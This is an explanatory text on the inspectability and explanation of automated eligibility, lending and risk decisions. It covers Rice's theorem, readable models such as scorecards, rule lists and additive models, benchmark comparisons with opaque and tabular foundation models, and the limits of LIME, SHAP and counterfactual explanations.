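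In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. For example, no checker can always tell whether a benefits program ever refuses someone who is entitled. Consider a program that first runs some other program, P, and then refuses everybody. It refuses an entitled person only if P stops, so a checker that could always answer the benefits question could also tell whether any program P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

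The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but an inspector may still be able to settle the question for a particular program. Eligibility rules are usually easy to inspect because they compare a fixed number of facts with fixed limits and then stop. The loan rule has only four combinations to check, since income can fall on either side of 20,000 and debt on either side of 40%. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, simplified seven existing rule systems and computed the result for every possible combination of facts, up to 5,376 combinations for the largest system.

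The more likely obstacle is the number of cases to check. A computer testing a million combinations a second would need about 36,500 years to get through every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts. Software that analyzes whole ranges of cases at once can often avoid testing each one, particularly if the programmers kept the rules separate.

### Kroll on inscrutability as a choice

Kroll (2018) takes a view close to that last point in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*. He acknowledges the mathematical limits but argues that designers can work around them. Whoever deploys a system has judged it fit for some purpose, formally or not, and others can demand the grounds for that judgement. They can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives those people rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. Kroll considers disclosure of source code neither necessary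 nor sufficient for understanding. He puts more weight on design documents, on tests that reviewers can examine alongside the code, and on building systems so that someone can reproduce a disputed result. He does not accept complexity as an excuse, because aviation systems are complex and still come with strong safety guarantees, and he calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

Horizon fits this account well, because it was opaque to postmasters while some of the people who built and ran it knew it made errors. Robodebt fits too, because a demand for its legal basis would have exposed the problem at the design stage. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme similarly recommended that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law and that agencies document the basis for their assumptions.

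The argument is less convincing for learned models. Kroll concludes that no system is wholly inscrutable partly because he counts knowing a system's goals and measured results as understanding it, but neither explains an individual decision.

### When one true reason is not enough

A person refused by a program normally gets a letter rather than the code, even if the program is lawful, readable and free of bugs. Language models increasingly write such explanations, and Arunkumar V tested whether they help. In the paper's main example, a family applying for US public housing has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home suitable to live in. Either fact alone bars the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, correctly explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family then brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused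 again because of the home.

To see when one reason is enough, define a reason as a minimal set of facts that forces a refusal whatever the other facts are. An explanation gives recourse if changing only the facts it cites could reverse the decision while the person still applies for the same thing. Let C be the set of cited facts that the person may change, and let R₁ to Rₖ be the reasons. The explanation gives recourse exactly when C contains at least one fact from every Rᵢ. If C misses a reason, that reason stays in place and still forces a refusal. If C includes a fact from each, the facts left unchanged contain no complete reason, so some change to the facts in C must lead to approval.

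A single reason is therefore enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason. Assets and home ownership have no fact in common. By contrast, a hypothetical grant might exclude students who work under 20 hours a week and students who live with their parents. Both reasons include being a student, so someone who learns either one in full can avoid both by leaving college.

Four of the seven rule systems control access to computer resources, and the other three cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, no single reason was enough in 95% to 100% of the refusals that had two or more reasons. In the seventh, the reasons share a fact and any one of them is enough. Under the housing rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 possible refusals have two or more reasons. These figures count each combination of facts once, so they don't show how often real applicants are in this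 position.

Arunkumar V then gave 20 language models sample cases from these systems and, in most conditions, the text of the rules, and scored 141,750 explanations. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program computed whether changing them could reverse the refusal. Checking 200 explanations by hand gave the same verdict in 95% of cases. The table shows how often the explanations gave recourse when the prompt asked only for a short note on why the system had refused the request.

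| Number of reasons | 11 small open models | 5 frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 84% |

On refusals with several reasons, checking whether the stated reason was true separated useful explanations from useless ones no better than chance (0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Language models had the same trouble when asked to judge whether the reasons were correct, and gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. When the models were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97. An auditor who reviews refusal letters should therefore ask whether acting on the explanation would work. A lender's duty to give the principal reasons doesn't guarantee that it will, because the letter can still leave out another reason that is enough for a refusal.

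Telling the models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that started below 90%. Three small models averaged 95% when given the complete list of reasons, computed from the rules. A benefits office with a readable program can compute that list itself, so it arguably doesn't need a language model to work out the reasons.

These rates are generous, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even a change the explanation doesn't mention. For example, under the three-line loan rule, someone with an income of 19,000 and a debt of 9,500 is refused at line 1, and the program reports that income is below 20,000. If the person gets a raise to 20,000, the debt is still 47.5% of income, and line 2 produces another refusal. An income of 23,750 would clear both lines, so the explanation passes the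 test even though the obvious way to follow it fails. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the person, their advice worked as written in only 8% to 56% of explanations. In the three benefit systems, 45% to 86% of the refusals with several reasons are impossible to reverse if facts such as citizenship and past convictions stay fixed, and an honest letter would have to tell the applicant so.

### Published rules and gaming

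Disclosing every rule also makes a system easier to game. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* gives the example of credit scoring, where an industry grew up to raise people's scores without making them more creditworthy. It considers disclosure to the people being assessed risky when they have strong incentives to game the system, they can work out how inputs affect decisions, and what the system measures differs from what it is meant to achieve. In those cases it recommends giving regulators, auditors and qualified researchers controlled access to the details.

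For eligibility rules, the objection is fairly weak. The law is public anyway, so keeping the program secret mainly hides where it departs from the law. A family that gets its assets below the limit has usually met the condition lawmakers set, and if it does so by temporarily moving money to a cousin, the remedy is a rule against that. The objection is much stronger for a rule that selects claims for a fraud check, because cheats could use a published threshold to work out how much they can claim without being checked. Arunkumar V similarly distinguishes benefits, where applicants should hear every reason or at least that there is more than one, from access control, where a full list could help an attacker.

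The Regulatory Review concedes that restricted disclosure makes it harder for people to challenge decisions, and that its value depends on how well the regulator understands what it receives. Academics and lawyers outside government exposed Robodebt, while people with inside knowledge of Horizon let the prosecutions go on. These cases suggest that at least some of those with access should be independent of the operator, and that where the software's output is evidence against someone, that person's own expert should have access too.

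## Choosing a learned model simple enough to read

A lender can get a learned model that people can read, like the loan scorecard, by restricting the forms of model that the training algorithm may produce. The restriction may reduce accuracy, and researchers have argued for years about how much.

### Scorecards, rule lists and trees

Scorecards are much older than machine learning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mentions one from 1928 that scored people's risk of violating parole, adding points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Algorithms can now choose the factors and the points. One of Rudin's examples uses five lines to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and each of the other three lines adds a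 point for past arrests.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone released at 45 with no earlier arrests scores −1, which means a risk of 11.9%. A 22-year-old with the same record scores 1, which means a risk of 50.0%. A judge can see at once how much age adds to the risk, and can object to it.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the reader tries in order. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years:

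1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 30-year-old with two prior offences matches none of the first three lines, so the prediction is no arrest. The list looks like something a police officer might have made up, but CORELS found it by minimising

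(share of training cases wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, a rule is included only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take impossibly long, but CORELS can rule out most lists without trying them. It found the best list for this data in under a minute.

A decision tree takes each case through a series of questions, along a single path to an answer. Trees can quickly grow too large to read. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) limited theirs to six questions per path because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Even a tree of that depth can have 64 endpoints. It is easy to follow one case through such a tree, but few people could keep the whole tree in mind.

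### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the facts about a case, and E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of default. Each f is a curve that converts one fact into a contribution, b is a starting value, and g converts the probability to a scale on which the contributions add up. For yes-or-no outcomes, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The loan scorecard has nearly the same form, but its curves move in steps.

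Suppose a lender fits such a model and looks up our applicant on each curve.

| Term | Applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value b | | −1.6 |
| Yearly income | 28,000 | +0.1 |
| Debt as a share of income | 45% | +0.9 |
| Missed payments | none | −0.5 |
| Time in current job | one year | +0.3 |
| Total | | −0.8 |

Log-odds of −0.8 correspond to a probability of 0.31, the same as the network's estimate. This is above the 0.25 cut-off, so the lender refuses. Debt raised the figure most. If the debt curve is at 0.55 where debt is 40% of income, paying off the 1,400 would bring the total to −1.15 and the probability to 0.24, and the lender would approve. Nobody needs a separate tool to work this out, and the reasons in the refusal letter come directly from the calculation.

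Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are additive models that learn their curves from many tiny decision trees. The algorithm cycles through the facts thousands of times, each time fitting a small tree to one fact alone to correct some of the remaining error. Adding up all the trees for debt gives the debt curve. An EBM can also include a few terms for pairs of facts, such as debt and time in the job, and a reader can view each pair as a coloured grid.

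Additive models are readable in a weaker sense than a four-line list. Billa and colleagues distinguish models a person can work through as a whole from models whose parts make sense separately, and put EBMs in the second group. A model with 400 inputs would have 400 curves to check. The curves also depend on the fitting method. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different algorithms for additive models led to different insights. The curve for debt therefore shows exactly what this model does with debt, but it is weaker evidence of how debt affects borrowers.

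### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, US researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of their models, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and with that care they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

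A neural network gave the most accurate predictions in that project, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. It had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern, possibly along with others that nobody had noticed.

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. They fitted an additive model with some terms for pairs of patient facts to pneumonia records and found it predicted at least as well as a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. The pneumonia data set in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, with 46 facts about each. The additive model also showed the asthma pattern and a similar one for a history of chest pain. Because each fact had its own term, the researchers could delete the asthma term or redraw it by hand.

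The pattern described the records correctly. It was dangerous only if used to decide whom to send home, because patients sent home would lose the care that had kept such patients alive. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would have made the pattern look like a success.

Someone who suspected a problem with asthma could also find such a pattern in an opaque model, by switching that input on and off and watching the predicted risk change. With the additive model, a doctor looking through the 46 graphs could find it without suspecting anything beforehand. But the doctor still needed medical knowledge to recognize that the graph was wrong, and a lender looking at a strange curve for time in the job may have no comparable knowledge.

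### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions when a readable model would do. She distrusts explanations computed after the fact, but most of her argument would hold even if they were accurate.

Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as income or number of arrests. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team made larger gains by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them. Tests that keep the data fixed don't measure these gains.

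Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about three-quarters of the forms for COMPAS, the reoffending score, will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms that have three entries. A judge who wants to consider a factor such as the seriousness of the current charge also needs to know whether the score already includes it. According to Rudin, the COMPAS score does not, and many judges may not know this.

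On the Broward County data, the CORELS list and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. This is a good argument against buying COMPAS, but weak evidence about whether complex models predict better. As Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring contest provides better evidence. The organisers asked for an opaque model of loan default with an explanation, but readable models performed just as well, and an additive one won a prize.

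Rudin proposes a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well. Sellers would have to show that no such model was available. Under a weaker version, organisations that introduce opaque models would have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, which would at least force them to try those methods. Neither version bans opaque models outright, and Rudin accepts that applying the mandate too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful problems.

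The mandate is difficult to apply because it depends on whether a good readable model exists. Producing one settles the question, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. A regulator would have to specify how hard the seller must look and how close two models must be to count as equal.

### The Rashomon argument

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect such searches to succeed often. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

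Suppose 100 loan applicants submit identical forms and 30 later default. Any model that uses only the form must give all 100 the same prediction, so it can't get more than 70 right, however complex it is. When much of the outcome is unpredictable in this way and the records are limited, many different models come close to the best achievable score.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of near-best models as

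R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

where F contains all the models under consideration, L is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is how much worse a model may be and still count. If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases and θ is one point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 21%.

The last step is to show that a simple model belongs to the set. Suppose some rule list agrees with the best model on 99% of the training cases. It can make at most one more error per hundred cases than the best model, so its error is at most 21%, which puts it in the set. Semenova and colleagues prove that the set contains simpler models under similar assumptions about how well one class of functions can approximate another. The larger and more varied the set, the better the chance that a simple model lies close to some member of it.

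They also suggest running several standard algorithms first as an easy check. If the algorithms all score about the same, the set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. On all 52 data sets they downloaded, allowing deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials reduced the error at first and then made little difference. This suggests that extra complexity soon stops helping within those families, but it doesn't show how they compare with a large neural network.

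The argument can fail in several ways. A large set of equally accurate models need not contain a simple one. For example, an enormous set of neural networks, trained from different random starts, may classify photographs equally well, but no short rule list comes close to their accuracy. Some patterns have no simple approximation of the required type. If an outcome depends on whether an even number of ten switches are on, each switch alone carries no information about it, so the best-fitting additive model has ten flat curves. A decision tree that captured the rule would need 1,024 endings.

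Even when a simple model exists, finding it can be very hard computationally. The tolerance θ also matters, because one extra percentage point of error could mean 10,000 more mistakes for a lender with a million applicants. The definition uses error on the training data, so anyone who finds a simple model still has to test it on new cases.

### Readable models against ordinary opaque ones

Measured comparisons are better evidence than an argument about what probably exists. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets (tables with a row for each case). They tuned every model extensively, for 68,500 runs in all, and concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. This contradicts the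 belief that only opaque models can be accurate, but a readable model may still perform worse than an opaque one on a particular lender's data.

Billa and colleagues published a larger comparison in January 2026, using 216 real data sets. They tested nine methods for predicting quantities on 137 of these and seven methods for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on the other 79. For quantities, EBMs came first, but symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was statistically indistinguishable from them in direct comparisons. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. EBMs also had a slight lead on yes-or-no outcomes, but most of the other methods overlapped too much to rank reliably.

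All sixteen methods were readable, so these results can't show what a lender gives up by avoiding opaque models, but they can help a lender decide which readable models to try. Since a loan default is a yes-or-no outcome, a lender should try several, and shouldn't conclude that readable models fail just because one decision tree does. An algorithm that searches for the smallest good tree produced smaller trees that predicted nearly as well as the standard method's, but it took about a hundred times as long to train.

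### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model, one of the newest kinds of opaque model, is a large neural network that its developers train in advance, often on artificial tables. A lender gives it a file of past loans along with the new application, and it outputs a prediction without further training. It is harder to read than the loan network because the lender's decision procedure consists of both the network and the entire loan file.

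*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 99 entries on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular data sets. The benchmark uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The last column below shows how much lower each model's error would be, on average, if it matched the best method on each data set.

| Model | Type | Elo | Possible cut in error |
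|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | Many trees added together | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | Additive | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model, tuned and combined | Linear | 988 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM about 70% of the time, and the leading foundation model should beat it about 98% of the time. The best EBM was 277 points behind the leader in the table that *TabArena* (2025) published in June 2025, and 703 points behind in October 2026. Ratings depend on which models are compared, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable, but the growth is too large to dismiss. When boosted trees such as CatBoost were the main alternative, it was fairly safe to claim that readable models do about as well as opaque ones on tabular data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) said that most algorithms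 tend to perform similarly on this type of data, which is now out of date as a general statement.

Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a model that is always slightly better gets a very high rating. The error column measures size, but it can make small improvements look large when a model is already nearly perfect. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is one minus the AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). Raising the AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 cuts that error by a third, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on another foundation model, found that two nearly solved data sets accounted for most of the model's remaining shortfall against a rival on this measure.

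A lender should also ask whether the benchmark resembles its own problem, because a lender's model is trained on past loans to predict future ones, and the economy may change in between. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that earlier foundation models did worse than well-tuned conventional models when the test cases came from a later period or an unfamiliar group. The paper's own model narrowed the gap, but tuned neural networks still led on those data sets. This is a reason to doubt the foundation models' lead, but it doesn't show that an EBM would have done better, because the tuned neural networks are also opaque. Cheng and colleagues list 41 methods for BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such data, and none of them is an EBM.

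Part of the gap probably comes from combinations of facts. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse where interactions among many features dominate. The models remain competitive on tabular data, especially small data sets. An opaque model can help find the important combinations. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) used a foundation model to choose four interactions and added them to an EBM, which then ranked above XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree model, on a collection of regression data sets. The foundation model plays no part in later decisions, so its opacity doesn't matter to the applicant.

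*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the final step of a foundation model with a weighted average of past outcomes, to make it more readable. The modified model did about as well as existing foundation models on 55 data sets. Our applicant's 0.31 would then mean that past borrowers who defaulted carried 31% of the weight, and the lender could look up who they were. But the network still determines which borrowers count as similar, and that part is as opaque as before.

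The lender also cannot tell from a description of its data whether the gap will be large, so it has to build both models and compare them. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that would predict when foundation models beat other models on the 51 TabArena data sets. They found one robust association, but it failed to predict the gap on held-out data sets.

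### Images, speech and open-ended language

For some kinds of input, no model that a person can follow in full comes close to the accuracy of an opaque one. A scorecard works because income and debt each mean something on their own. Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself, and moving a face slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels. Speech has a similar problem, since it reaches the computer as thousands of sound-pressure readings a second. A program that answers arbitrary questions in ordinary language has to handle more sentences than anyone could write rules for. In all these cases the model has to learn its own features, and most of the opacity comes from that step.

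Rudin argues that readable models can work for images. She describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. They classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from, and their answers do come from these comparisons. But many layers of opaque calculation determine what counts as a resemblance, so a reader can see which sparrow's head the network matched but not why it scored the two heads as similar.

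An organisation can sometimes use an opaque model to prepare the inputs and leave the decision to a readable one. A lender might use an opaque model to read the income from a photographed payslip, then enter that figure into the scorecard, which makes the decision. The applicant can check the figure against the payslip. This works when the intermediate result is a fact that someone can verify. It is not much help when the task is to spot a tumour that doctors cannot reliably describe.

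### Testing against a readable challenger

For decisions based on tabular data, a regulator can require the firm to compare its opaque model with a challenger model simple enough to read. Before anyone sees the results, the firm and the regulator should agree on the measure of performance, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, and how simple the challenger must be. Both models should be trained on the same records, developed with comparable effort, and tested on cases more recent than the training data. Because a firm that wants to keep its opaque model has an incentive to build a weak challenger, an independent team should build the challenger, or at least be free to try to improve it.

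*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and preferring a complex one only if the gain is "both significant and relevant". A gain can meet one condition without meeting the other, as a hypothetical test on 5,000 loans shows.

| | Readable model right | Readable model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model right | 4,000 | 150 |
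| Opaque model wrong | 120 | 730 |

The opaque model is right on 83.0% of cases and the readable one on 82.4%. Only the 270 cases where one model alone is right can separate them. The gap is (150 − 120) / 5,000, or 0.6 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(150 + 120 − 30² / 5,000) / 5,000 ≈ 0.0033,

or 0.33 points, and 1.96 times that on either side gives a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 1.24 points.

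Because the interval includes zero, the firm has not shown that its opaque model is more accurate. It also has not shown that the models are equally accurate, since the data are compatible with a gap of 1.24 points, or 1,240 extra mistakes per 100,000 applications. If the agreed limit was 1.5 points, the readable model has passed, because the whole interval lies below it. If the limit was one point, the test is inconclusive, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Rudin's mandate puts that burden on the seller, so the lender would have to use the readable model or collect more evidence.

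More evidence might settle it. If 20,000 cases produced the same proportions, with 600 and 480 in place of 150 and 120, the interval would shrink to between 0.28 and 0.92 points. The opaque model's advantage would then be statistically clear but still below a one-point limit. Further testing cannot decide whether 0.6 points justifies using a model nobody can read, because that is a judgement about lending.

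The totals also don't show who bears the mistakes. The 150 cases might mostly be loans that the readable model would wrongly have granted, while the 120 might be people the opaque model would wrongly have refused. The firm should report the two kinds of error separately, and for different groups of applicants. A test on past loans also covers few of the people the old system refused, because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. The models may differ most on those people.

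The 150 cases are also the best place to look for improvements. If many of them involve, say, self-employed people with high debts and long careers, a paired term for debt and time in the job might recover most of the difference. The team would then need new cases for the next comparison, because it would have used these to design the model.

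## Explaining an opaque predictor after the fact

If the readable challenger performs worse than the network by more than the agreed limit, the lender may keep the network, but it must still give refused applicants the reasons for their refusal. Nobody can read those reasons from 2.4 million weights. Lenders usually run altered applications through the network, see how the score changes, and build an explanation of the decision from the results. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that lenders commonly use the methods LIME and SHAP for this. Counterfactual search is the main alternative.

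### LIME: a simple local copy

A function that twists and turns overall may still be nearly straight close to one applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. For a loan, it works roughly like this:

1. Make several thousand copies of the application and change some of the facts in each.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the score.
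3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real application and σ sets how fast the weight fades.
4. Fit a linear formula with only a few facts in it to the scores, so that errors on the nearest copies count most.

The formula is the explanation. For our applicant it might be

risk ≈ 0.31 + 0.9 × (debt share − 0.45) − 0.04 × (years in job − 1).

Ten more percentage points of debt would then add 0.09 to the risk, and another year in the job would subtract 0.04. The formula indicates which facts matter for people very like this applicant, and whether they raise or lower the risk. It depends on σ, which someone has to choose. With a small σ, the formula covers only tiny changes, while a large σ brings into the fit borrowers for whom debt affects risk differently.

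LIME can be very good at exposing a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers, a flaw that the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

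### SHAP: dividing up the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP takes the gap between an applicant's score and an average score, and assigns a share of it to each fact about the applicant.

Take a small hypothetical model that uses only income and debt, and an applicant whose predicted risk of default is 0.70. To find the risk with income alone known, the software keeps the applicant's income, borrows the debt of each person in a reference population in turn, and averages the predictions. Suppose it gets these values:

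| Facts known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Income | 0.20 |
| Debt | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.70 |

If income comes first, it adds 0.10 and debt then adds 0.50. If debt comes first, it adds 0.20 and income then adds 0.40. SHAP averages over the two orders, so income gets (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25 and debt, the main reason, gets (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35. These add up to 0.60, the difference between the average prediction and the applicant's.

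Suppose the lender replaces the reference population with its mortgage customers, who have larger debts but also higher incomes, so their average risk is still 0.10. Combining the applicant's income with those larger debts raises the middle value for income to 0.40, and combining the applicant's debt with those higher incomes lowers the middle value for debt to 0.20. Income now gets (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.40, and debt gets (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. Income is now the main reason, although the model, the applicant and the predicted risk of 0.70 have not changed.

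Both calculations are correct, but they explain how the applicant differs from two different groups of people. The scorecard had a milder version of this problem, since the choice of comparison group changed its second reason but not its first. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two population groups, in which changing the reference data moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

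For any number of facts, the credit for fact i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of facts, v(S) is the predicted risk when only the facts in S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing the score meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the score, a missing fact must get no credit, and a fact must not lose credit when a change to the model makes it contribute more. The proof doesn't solve the problem of the two populations, because it applies only after somebody has decided what v(S) means, and that decision includes choosing the reference population.

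Our network's 400 inputs have 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, too many to evaluate, so the software has to sample them. It also usually treats the inputs as independent, which can produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Training did not constrain the network's outputs for such applicants, but those outputs still affect the explanation.

### Counterfactual search

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted explanations that help people act. Their example is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. An ideal search finds the smallest change to the application that would change the decision. Real software tries altered applications, discards those the model still refuses, and looks for small changes among the rest, but it seldom guarantees that it has found the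 smallest.

Finding the smallest change that would alter a decision also requires a scale, because somebody has to decide how 1,000 of income compares with six months in a job. Whatever the scale, there are usually many counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in a German credit data set with 20 features. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied ones, which helps, but a letter listing 100 would be useless, so somebody still has to choose which to include.

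| Method | Question it can help with | Possible result for a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | What moves the score for people very like this one? | More debt raises the risk; more time in the job lowers it |
| SHAP | Why does this score differ from the average of a chosen group? | Debt accounts for 0.35 of the gap and income for 0.25 |
| Counterfactual search | What change would have reversed the decision? | Debt at 38% of income |

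People often use an answer to one of these questions as if it answered another. The local formula gives our applicant a risk of 0.23 after two more years in the job, which would mean approval. But the formula may not hold that far from the present application, so the lender would have to run the network on that case to find out.

### Known failures

A copy can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how it gets them. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to the reoffending scores from COMPAS, included race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a copy can give weight to race when the original never uses it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. (That wouldn't make the scores fair. Whether they harm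 Black defendants is a separate question, and figures on outcomes bear on it more directly than a copy does.)

The explanations can also be unstable. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, cites a 2018 finding by Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola that slightly different inputs can get dramatically different explanations even when the prediction is the same. A complex model may really treat two similar applicants differently, which could justify different explanations for them, but it can't justify different explanations from repeat runs on the same applicant. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned about uncertainty in LIME's results, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an example from lending. Two runs of the same SHAP software on the same model and the same refused applicant produced different main reasons, with savings, the checking account and credit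 history at the top in the second run. The model was highly confident in this refusal, so the problem isn't limited to borderline cases, and the paper found it across several data sets, types of model and ways of sampling.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) tested six explanation methods on four data sets and eight models. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners had no principled way to resolve the disagreements. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods may measure different things and need not match. But they argue that if the methods are all reasonable but give different reasons, the person who chooses the method also determines which reason is given.

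They trace this to the lack of any ground truth. A complicated function has no unique division of credit among its inputs, so an assessor can reject methods that ignore the model altogether but cannot show that one of two plausible explanations is "more correct". Some claims about an opaque model are still true or false. For example, anyone who can run the network can find out whether it approves our applicant at 38% debt.

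Even a sound attribution may not help the person who receives it. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested whether explanations gave applicants at least one fact they could change, on its own, to get approved. On a set of home-equity credit data, 92.7% of LIME's explanations and 77.3% of SHAP's did not. No method could have found such a fact for everyone, because only 41.0% of the people refused by the paper's logistic regression model could reverse the decision with a single change. But LIME and SHAP also didn't give higher scores to the facts that would have led to approval if changed. Restricting SHAP to facts that people can change raised its success rate only from 22.7% to 29.7%. Scoring each fact by how often changing it leads to approval solved the problem, because it measures what the applicant wants to know.

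*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value to people who want to contest a decision. Suppose the network marks our applicant down for living in a district where many people default. The applicant has good grounds to complain, but hears only the counterfactual that less debt would have led to approval. This is true but doesn't reveal that the district affected the decision.

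### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference average:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each fact, the method gives each fact the credit it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes between a baseline input and the real one.

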